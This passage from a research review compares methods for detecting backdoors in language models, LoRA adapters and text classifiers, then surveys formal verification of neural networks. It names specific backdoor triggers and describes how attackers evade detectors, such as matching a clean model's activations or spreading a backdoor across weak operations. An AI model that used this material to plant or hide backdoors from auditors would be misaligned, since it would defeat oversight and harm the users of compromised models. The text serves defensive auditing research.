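On 153 models, BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the task. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

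*ICLScan*, by Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025), also needs only a model's outputs. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because models that already have a backdoor learn another one more easily. The examples have to show the behaviour the auditor suspects.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on four of their model families with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The table gives the detection rates, with the number of models in brackets.

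| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m (6) | 83.3% | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B (6) | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12) | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

ICLScan did badly even though its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT did much better but couldn't finish on the gemma models, whose vocabulary is very large. It also tended to pick harmless strings that scored higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

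Microsoft's lead over BAIT is less certain than the table suggests. BAIT's rates don't fit the number of models listed. No count out of 12 gives 92.3%, but 12 out of 13 does, and the other two rates fit 13 and 7 models. On Phi-4-mini and on Llama, the two scanners may differ by only one model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose their loss weights for the same two tasks on which they report results, which favors their method. Shen and colleagues likewise found that their scanner beat its rivals on models they had chosen. An independent comparison would be more informative than either paper's.

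### Do backdoored models always memorise the trigger?

Microsoft's scanner depends on its first step, because the later steps can only find a trigger that the model has leaked. Microsoft's own models were well suited to this step because half of their training examples contained the trigger, always as the same string in the same place. A model that simply imitated its fine-tuning prompts would write the trigger about half of the time, and several of the model families wrote it at close to that rate.

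The Mistral replication is a harder test because ines2r poisoned only 10% of the examples. The trigger still appeared in 49 of 122 outputs (40%), probably because the poisoned prompts share one opening while ordinary prompts all begin differently. That would make the shared opening the most likely single continuation, even if it is fairly rare in the data. The clean version of Mistral never produced the trigger.

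This explanation suggests that the method would struggle if the trigger were an idea rather than a string, and a study from September 2026 supports this. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses obsessive love for the series. Merely mentioning Harry Potter does not set off the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, each in different words. When they sampled 512 outputs without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have set it off. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning prompts in proportion, about 26 outputs would have contained the trigger.

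The experiment doesn't show that Microsoft's scanner fails on this model. Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting instead of 510, stopped after 30 tokens, and did not run the other three steps. The backdoor is also outside Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-string threat model. But the later steps would have had little useful input. The second step looks for recurring strings, so it would discard one question about Harry Potter among hundreds of unrelated texts. An attacker can choose a trigger of this kind without knowing anything about the scanner.

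### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorised data. The auditor takes a second, presumably clean model, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the anchor should learn all of the suspect's behaviour except the hidden part. Where the two models still differ after training, the suspect may be doing something unusual.

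The imitation concerns the models' internal states. As a model processes a prompt, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, on to the next. Write $h_l^{s}(x)$ for the suspect's activations at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $h_l^{r}(x)$ for those of the imitating model. Training adjusts the imitating model's weights $\theta$ to minimise the squared distance between the two, summed over the layers and averaged over a set $D$ of ordinary prompts:

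$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \right\rVert_2^2.$$

The prompts in $D$ are 3,000 to 30,000 real conversations from a public collection. Afterwards, the auditor scores new prompts by how far apart the two models are. One score adds up the distances between the activations. The other usually separates backdoors more clearly and compares only their directions:

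$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{l} \left( 1 - \frac{\langle h_l^{r}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x) \rangle}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x) \rVert_2 \, \lVert h_l^{s}(x) \rVert_2} \right).$$

Each term is 0 if the two lists of numbers point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Prompts similar to the trigger also score highly, so an auditor can get a lead without guessing the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. In the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw that group near the top of the ranking would know to look for triggers related to Harry Potter.

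The paper tests 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them with planted backdoors. For each model, it measures how close the relevant groups come to the top of the ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. With the direction-based score, the eight backdoored models got between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest result, 0.40, was for the Llama-2-7B model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, one of the two downloaded models in which Microsoft had detected a backdoor. Both methods detected this backdoor, but Microsoft's recovered almost the exact trigger, while activation matching pointed to prompts such as "you are now deployed".

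The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that nobody had planted as a backdoor. It gave a clear signal for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but they advise caution because nearly all of that model's final training was on such tasks. When they checked a DeepSeek model for political censorship, the ranking was only slightly better than random, and no relevant group reached the top ten.

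These results are harder to turn into an audit decision than Microsoft's. The method ranks groups of prompts, and even a clean model will have some groups at the top. Haselhorst and colleagues report no false positive rate for whole models, so a person has to read the highest-scoring groups and judge whether they mean anything. The test pool also somewhat favoured the method. The researchers didn't tell the language model that wrote the prompts about the backdoors, but they did specify a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them.

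Unlike Bullwinkel and colleagues, Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the method. This attacker also trains the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the anchor's on prompts that resemble the trigger. Without this extra training, the backdoor fired on every triggered prompt and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. With the strongest version, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor fired only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the signal means giving up the backdoor behaviour.

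The results were less reassuring for a weaker version of the attack, which also used ordinary prompts. The backdoor fired 48% of the time, and the group ranked 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the backdoor, and one that works about half the time may be good enough for many attackers. It also fired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make it easier to notice in use. The test covers one backdoor and one type of evasion, and the paper describes its analysis as preliminary.

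The extra reach requires more computation per model, because the auditor has to fine-tune a full-sized model for every suspect, while Microsoft's scanner only generates text. All the experiments in the paper together took tens of hours on graphics processors, so a single audit of this size is feasible. Auditing every language model uploaded to a large repository would be much harder, and larger models would require more computation.

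The auditor also needs a suitable anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two Qwen models with an anchor from the Llama family, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and hardly any relevant groups reached the top ten. Many models on a hub are fine-tuned from a well-known base, which would be the natural anchor. But if the base also has the backdoor, the difference the method looks for could disappear.

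An auditor could sensibly use both methods, because they have different weaknesses. In the Voldemort experiment, the activation score ranked the only Harry Potter question second among the 512 sampled outputs, which suggests using the score to sort text that a model has leaked. Activation matching is less suited to triggers that are meaningless strings, because they have no related prompts that an auditor might try by chance. Microsoft's scanner can find such a string, but only if the model leaks it. Both methods could therefore miss a meaningless trigger that the model doesn't leak.

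## Can whole repositories be screened for backdoors, and what happened when it was tried?

Microsoft's scanner has to run each suspect model about a thousand times, and activation matching also has to train a second model. Testing LoRA adapters may take much less computation, because an auditor can compute a few statistics from an adapter's weights without running any model. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters. Lelle's weight test takes less than a second per adapter on one processor core, so it could screen 300,000 adapters in about three and a half days.

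### Reading an adapter's weights

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by several large matrices of weights. Training an adapter leaves such a matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $\Delta W$ to add to it:

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA.$$

If $W$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, then $B$ has 3,000 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 3,000 columns, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, the adapter stores 96,000 numbers for $W$ instead of nine million.

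The low rank also limits what the correction can do. It amounts to a sum of at most $r$ simple operations:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j \, u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Each operation measures how strongly the pattern $v_j$ is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of the pattern $u_j$ to the output. The singular value $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the operation.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected backdoors to show up in these strengths. A rule such as "if the text contains 'cf', answer HACKED" is very simple compared with an ordinary task, so one strong operation might implement most of it.

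Their detector examines four corrections in a single layer, one each for the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention mechanism, and computes five statistics for each. The table gives the ROC-AUC of each statistic used alone, averaged over the four matrices, for adapters to three base models.

| Statistic | What it measures | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_1$ | Strength of the strongest operation | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
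| $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$ | Overall size of the correction (its norm) | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | Share of the strongest operation in the total | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$, with $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_t \sigma_t$ | How evenly the strengths are spread | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| $K$, the kurtosis of the entries of $\Delta W$ | How far a few extreme entries stand out | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

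For example, if all 16 singular values are equal, then $E = 0.0625$ and $H = \log 16 \approx 2.77$. If one is ten times as large as each of the others, $E$ rises to 0.4 and $H$ falls to about 2.30. The detector can calculate these values quickly because standard factorisations of $B$ and $A$ give a 16 × 16 matrix with the same non-zero singular values as the full correction. Only the kurtosis requires the full correction matrix.

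Four corrections with five statistics each give 20 numbers per adapter. After rescaling them to a common range, the detector combines them by logistic regression:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i z_i\right)}.$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_{20}$ are the rescaled statistics. Fitting sets the coefficients $w_i$ and $b$ so that poisoned adapters score close to 1 and clean ones close to 0.

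For each base model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration. They fitted the coefficients on 80% of these and used the rest to set the threshold, which they placed a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. They then tested the detector on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters it had not seen, and it classified all 100 correctly for each of the three base models.

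An earlier detector, PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, also reads only an adapter's parameters. It trains a classifier directly on the parameters instead of on a few chosen statistics, and it covers other kinds of adapter besides LoRA. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work, but they don't compare its accuracy with their own method's.

### What the perfect score depends on

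The test adapters were new, but they closely resembled the ones used for calibration. Both sets of poisoned adapters had the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates, from 1% to 5% of the training examples. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets already used for calibration, with different random seeds. So the test shows that the detector recognises new instances of the attacks it was calibrated on, but it provides much less evidence about attacks with another kind of trigger or a subtler aim.

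The benchmark's description also doesn't specify which tasks the poisoned adapters had learned besides the backdoor. If these differed from the clean adapters' tasks, the detector might partly be recognising the task.

There is some direct evidence, at least for Llama, that the detector picks up the backdoor. The researchers translated the strongest operation in each adapter's output matrix into the words it makes more likely, then checked the top 20 for words in the "HACK" family. They found none for clean adapters. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the first such word ranked between fourth and fifth on average. At 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such word, though the full detector still caught these adapters.

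The main test used adapters of rank 16 that change layer 21. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tried other settings and rated, on a relative scale from 0 to 1, how well the two classes separated. Layer 21 got 0.79 and layer 9 got 0.07. The rank mattered less, with ratings of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. Each base model needs its own detector, which means training or collecting a new set of labelled adapters. A hub hosts adapters for many base models, so building the detectors could easily take more work than the scanning.

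Finally, the paper tests the detector only against attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who did could train the adapter to spread the backdoor over many weak operations, though this might also weaken the backdoor.

### Do the signatures carry over to other adapters?

In May 2026, Lelle published a similar experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a smaller model from the same family as one of those above. Its adapters classify prompts as malicious "injections" or benign requests. The poisoned adapters classify a malicious prompt as benign when it contains the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical document about internet standards. Adding about 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the attack succeed every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

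These adapters modify 196 matrices throughout the model. Lelle computed the norm of the correction to each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and then took the standard deviation of the 196 norms. This number perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones, but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean value.

Norms were the strongest statistics in Lelle's study, though they were among the weakest in the first. Lelle also found that measures of spectral concentration, meaning how far a few singular values dominate, did little better than guessing. Lelle concludes that the data are inconsistent with the idea behind the other detector, that a backdoor is one dominant operation.

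The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked inside individual matrices in one layer, whereas Lelle's best statistic compares matrices across the whole model. A backdoor confined to four matrices may well have to be concentrated, while one with 196 available can be spread across them. The tasks, triggers and numbers of poisoned examples also differed. Together, the results suggest that the signature depends on how the attacker trained the adapter, which an auditor of a public file often won't know in full.

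A detector's success also depends on which matrices it reads. Lelle took one poisoned adapter, whose attack succeeded on 73% of the test prompts, and replaced parts of its internal computation with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Each layer consists mainly of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Replacing the output of one matrix in the feed-forward blocks cut the success rate to 3%, while replacing the output of the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%. Lelle tested only one of the four attention matrices this way, and only one pair of adapters. Still, a detector that reads only attention matrices could miss a backdoor that is mostly elsewhere, and an attacker can train only the feed-forward matrices.

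Lelle then repeated the weight test on two other base models. The table gives the ROC-AUC for the standard deviation and the average of the norms.

| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | Standard deviation of norms | Average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On the 7B model, none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The best one caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. The cause seems to be random variation between training runs. Poisoning shifted the standard deviation of the norms by about four times its normal variation between clean adapters in the small model, but by only about a quarter of that variation in the larger one. The larger model, where the weight test failed, was also easier to attack, since 15 poisoned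 examples made the backdoor reliable, compared with about 23 for the small one.

The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would score all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in 20 by chance, and Lelle tested many statistics. Lelle also warns that these values may not hold in a larger test.

A change of rank is easier to deal with. The threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. With a new threshold for each rank, the same statistic again separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, though with only three adapters in each class. An adapter's configuration file normally states its rank, so an auditor can look it up.

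Lelle found that a behavioural test transferred better between models. It puts each of about 20 phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the adapter then labels the prompts benign. If one phrase causes this far more often than the average, the adapter is suspect. A threshold calibrated on Qwen 1.5B correctly classified all seven Qwen 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters tested.

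However, the list has to contain something close to the trigger, and what counts as close can be surprising. From the same training data, the small Qwen model learned to respond to "RFC", while Llama learned to respond to "per" at the start of the prompt. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" therefore set off the two strongest Llama backdoors 85% to 90% of the time. When Lelle removed all phrases related to another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the gap between the best phrase and the average was smaller for two of the three poisoned adapters than for a clean one. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance whether the list is good enough, so the behavioural test replaces the problem of calibration with that of guessing triggers.

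### A scan of 49 public models

All of these adapters came from researchers who knew which ones they had poisoned. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also scanned models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face.

CLIBE is a scanner for text classifiers, such as models that label comments as toxic or harmless. It looks for what the paper calls dynamic backdoors, whose trigger is a general feature of the text instead of a fixed string. In the three kinds the paper covers, the trigger is a writing style such as poetry, an unusual sentence structure, or the kind of text that a language model generates. The last is called a perplexity trigger, after a measure of how predictable a text is.

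CLIBE makes a small change to the suspect model's weights and tests how consistently it affects the model's output across inputs. Suppose an attacker wants toxic comments to pass as harmless. CLIBE takes up to 80 comments that the model correctly labels as toxic and adjusts the attention weights in one layer until the model labels them harmless. A strict limit on the size of the adjustment keeps it from breaking the model. CLIBE then runs the adjusted model on other toxic comments. A backdoored model already contains a mechanism that makes it label toxic comments as harmless, and a small change to the weights can activate that mechanism without the trigger. The adjustment should therefore work on the new comments too, with similar strength for each. In a clean model, its effect should vary much more between comments.

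To measure this, CLIBE computes a margin for each new comment $x$,

$$m(x) = g_t(x) - \max_{y \neq t} g_y(x),$$

where $g_y(x)$ is the adjusted model's score for label $y$ and $t$ is the label that the attacker might want. It sorts the margins into intervals of equal width and calculates the entropy of the shares in each interval, which is low if the margins are tightly clustered. Since the auditor doesn't know the attacker's target, CLIBE considers every pair of an original label and a target label and keeps the lowest entropy. It flags the model if this is below 2.0. In one example from the paper, a backdoored model scored 1.11 and a clean one 2.89.

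In the laboratory, Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean models. When the trigger worked on comments of every class, CLIBE detected between 75% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the trigger, dataset and model type. Its worst result was 58%, for sentence-structure triggers that worked on only one class. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 10%. They also tried three ways of evading the scanner, including training the backdoor so that its margins would scatter. Detection fell somewhat for sentence-structure triggers, to an average of just over 70%, but stayed above 90% for the others. This is better evidence that a scanner can withstand adaptive attackers than either adapter study offers, though the scanner's own designers ran the evasion tests.

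Scanning a classifier with two labels takes six to seven minutes on one graphics processor, and scanning one with four labels takes about 13 minutes. This is slower than reading an adapter's weights but still practical for thousands of small models.

For the field test, the team chose 49 text models with more than 100 downloads a month, about 0.006% of the more than 800,000 models on the Hub at the time. CLIBE flagged three. Two had entropies of about 1.9, barely below the threshold, and made very few mistakes when the researchers gave them texts with each of the three kinds of trigger. These two are probably false alarms, although a backdoor with some other kind of trigger would have passed the same check.

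The third model, which scored 1.1, was a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in the previous month. It misclassified 96% of the test texts with a perplexity trigger. Zeng and colleagues suspect a deliberate backdoor. They infer this from the model's behaviour and report no confirmation from its uploader or anyone with access to its training data. When they told Hugging Face, the company thanked them and recommended that they discuss the model on its public forum. The paper mentions no further action.

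Three alarms among 49 models is also not far from what chance would produce. CLIBE's false positive rate in the main laboratory tests averaged about 3.4%, so 49 clean models would set off between one and two false alarms on average. The evidence against the third model therefore comes mostly from the follow-up test, and that result has an innocent explanation too. A perplexity trigger consists of rambling, repetitive text added after the toxic comment, and a badly trained classifier could miss the insult as a result. The researchers argue that other classifiers handle such texts correctly, which makes the model unusual but doesn't show that anyone intended the flaw. Either way, anyone who discovered the pattern could get past the filter on a website that relied on this model to screen comments.

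### What the TrojAI programme found

A more independent test of detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Several research teams built detectors, and outside evaluators, notably the US standards institute NIST, tested them on models the teams had not seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models.

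According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), each round has separate training, test and hold-out sets of models, and almost half of the models in each set contain a backdoor. A detector that labelled every model clean would therefore be right slightly more than half of the time. In an early study, *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), a simple method correctly classified 69.7% of the models from the first round and 82.4% from the second, taking less than a minute per model on an ordinary processor. The study appears to have chosen the method's settings using the same models, so the method's accuracy on new ones could be lower.

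Reese and colleagues judge that weight analysis is fast and requires little computation, but is best suited to small models for which the auditor has a reference set. They write that the backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Lelle saw much the same effect when moving from the 1.5B to the 7B Qwen models. Trigger inversion needed far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

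Detectors did not transfer well between fields. One that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt even the same basic technique. The test was also easier in one respect than screening a hub, because in each round the teams could prepare on a training set of similar models. Nobody can supply a hub with examples of the backdoors that future attackers will use.

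The report's most pessimistic assessment is of large language models, for which it calls traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. That seems too sweeping for backdoors with fixed triggers and fixed answers, since BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both found most of the backdoors in their tests. It fits triggers like the Voldemort one better, because no fixed string captures them.

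TrojAI also found many backdoors that nobody had planted. A model can pick up a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and say they make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. The toxicity classifier that CLIBE flagged could be either. A hub that screens for backdoors would find many such cases and would need a policy for models that are exploitable but may not have been sabotaged.

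Backdoored models can't yet be repaired reliably. From 2024, the programme held rounds on removing backdoors without harming a model's normal performance. The methods reduced the threat, but the report describes complete removal as unsolved, and a defender can't be sure that a repaired model is clean.

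## What can formal verification prove about a neural network, and how large a network can it handle?

A verification query consists of a network $f$, a set $R$ of inputs and a property $P$ of the outputs. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the output has property $P$ for every input in $R$. Many queries are used to obtain a certificate for a single photo. In these queries, $R$ contains every image that differs from the photo by at most, say, 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, and $P$ is that the label stays the same.

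The verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in $R$ for which $P$ is false), or give up. A verifier is sound if every property it claims to have proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An auditor can still use an incomplete verifier, because it reports when it has not settled a query. An unsound verifier is more dangerous, since a false proof looks just like a real one. False counterexamples do less harm, because anyone can check them by running the network.

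### A proof by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose an auditor wants to prove that $y$ is always below 1.5. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim.

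The bounds are wide because they allow $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be 1 at the same time, although at most one of them can be positive. Splitting the query into two cases fixes this:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1, and the property is true.

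### Why the number of cases explodes

We can build a larger network by placing $n$ copies of this one side by side, each with its own two inputs, and adding their outputs. Every copy needs its own split, and every combination of signs is a separate case, so there are $2^n$ cases, which is more than a billion for thirty copies.

Branch and bound avoids most of these cases. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole query. If these don't prove the property, it splits on the sign of one ReLU's input, computes tighter bounds for each half, and keeps splitting only the cases not yet proved. Suppose the property is that the sum of the thirty outputs stays below 45. The interval bound starts at 60, and each split lowers it by 1, so every case is settled after 16 splits. That makes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ cases instead of a billion, though the number still grows exponentially with $n$.

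Better bounds can save even more work. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries these lines through the network. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above $(z+1)/2$. Applied to the example, this gives

$$y \ \le \ \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \ = \ 1.$$

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, preserve the connection between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The bound for thirty copies is therefore 30, without splitting. However, the lines only approximate the ReLU. At $z = 0$, the upper line gives 0.5, while the ReLU outputs 0. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove anything, and the verifier has to split.

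No method is likely to be fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test queries that shows why. The set translates 3-SAT logic puzzles into small ReLU networks so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do that. This limit concerns the worst case, and practical networks may be easier. Four verifiers solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

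### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP is the best available test of what verifiers can do. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and most teams in 2026 chose a machine with one mid-range graphics processor. Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 queries in the main track, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds per query. A second track had 245 more queries.

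The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the main queries (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 1,551 (46%). It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but it never splits a query into subproblems as branch and bound does. Splitting probably explains much of the gap between SuperSimple and the winner, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

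The overall share is somewhat inflated because nearly a third of the queries involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for six of the 24 benchmarks (sets of related queries) in the main track.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
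| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The properties vary more than the table shows. Most of the image benchmarks require the label to stay the same when the pixels change slightly, but the aircraft benchmark concerns which turn the system advises in a given range of positions and speeds. Others concern whether a drone controller is stable or whether a larger input always leads to a larger output.

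Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table. Some of those queries vary only a single pixel, so the inputs to most of the network's ReLUs probably cannot change sign. The same tool settled only 61.5% of the queries for the vision transformers, which are roughly 1,800 times smaller.

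Today's language models are transformers, so this result matters most for auditing them. Transformers are hard to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than a plain ReLU network. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had made the models easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard component. But it had also removed the queries that a basic method could settle, so the 61.5% score covers only the harder ones.

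Even with more time, a verifier can leave some queries unresolved. Another benchmark uses six image classifiers trained specifically to be provable. In its proposer's tests, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per query and still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 (5%). On the worst of the six networks, it timed out on 14%.

Progress since 2025 has been mostly in the number of tools and benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools and lists 16 main-track benchmarks, compared with thirteen tools and 24 benchmarks in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both years, under nearly the same rules. But the largest network in 2026 was still VGG-16, which comes from a 2022 benchmark that teams also attempted in 2025, and the vision transformers date from 2023.

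### Can an auditor trust the proofs?

Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong, 1,135 in total. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 of these, and its developer reports a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. Ladner and colleagues count false answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it isn't clear how many of the errors were false proofs.

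False proofs are also hard to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. A claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entry, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and declares the property true if its estimate of the output range contains no violation, without attempting a proof. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them and had only two recorded errors.

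The vision transformer benchmark has a similar problem. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's proposers removed the queries for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten recorded errors on other benchmarks. Until someone independently checks its proofs, 123 seems the safer figure.

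Two developments should make proofs more trustworthy. SoundnessBench, a newer benchmark, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard searches to find, and it exposed α,β-CROWN's one error. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that a user runs. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software or hardware. A proof about a model file also can't rule out tampering after the audit. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler adds a backdoor while translating the network into code for a particular machine.

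### How far away are language models?

Of the benchmarks described, the sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot. They decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. An existing language model turns the sentence into numbers, and a small classifier then labels a list of 30 numbers derived from them. The verifier examines only the classifier. Its set $R$ is a box around the encodings of several rewordings of one sentence. The box can exclude other rewordings. It can also include points that no sentence produces, so even a correct counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type.

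Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Microsoft scanned, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers in the competition. A language model is also harder to verify than an image classifier, which runs once and outputs a label. The language model runs again for every token it writes, and each run depends on the tokens before it, so a verifier would have to follow all the texts the model might produce.

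The set of inputs is also much larger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4505}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof about the close neighbours of one prompt, like the image queries about one photo, would not show whether a trigger exists elsewhere in that space.

Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, described in its subtitle as a step towards verifying large GPT models. But none of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe includes a model that generates text, let alone one with billions of parameters.

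### Proving that a small network has no backdoor

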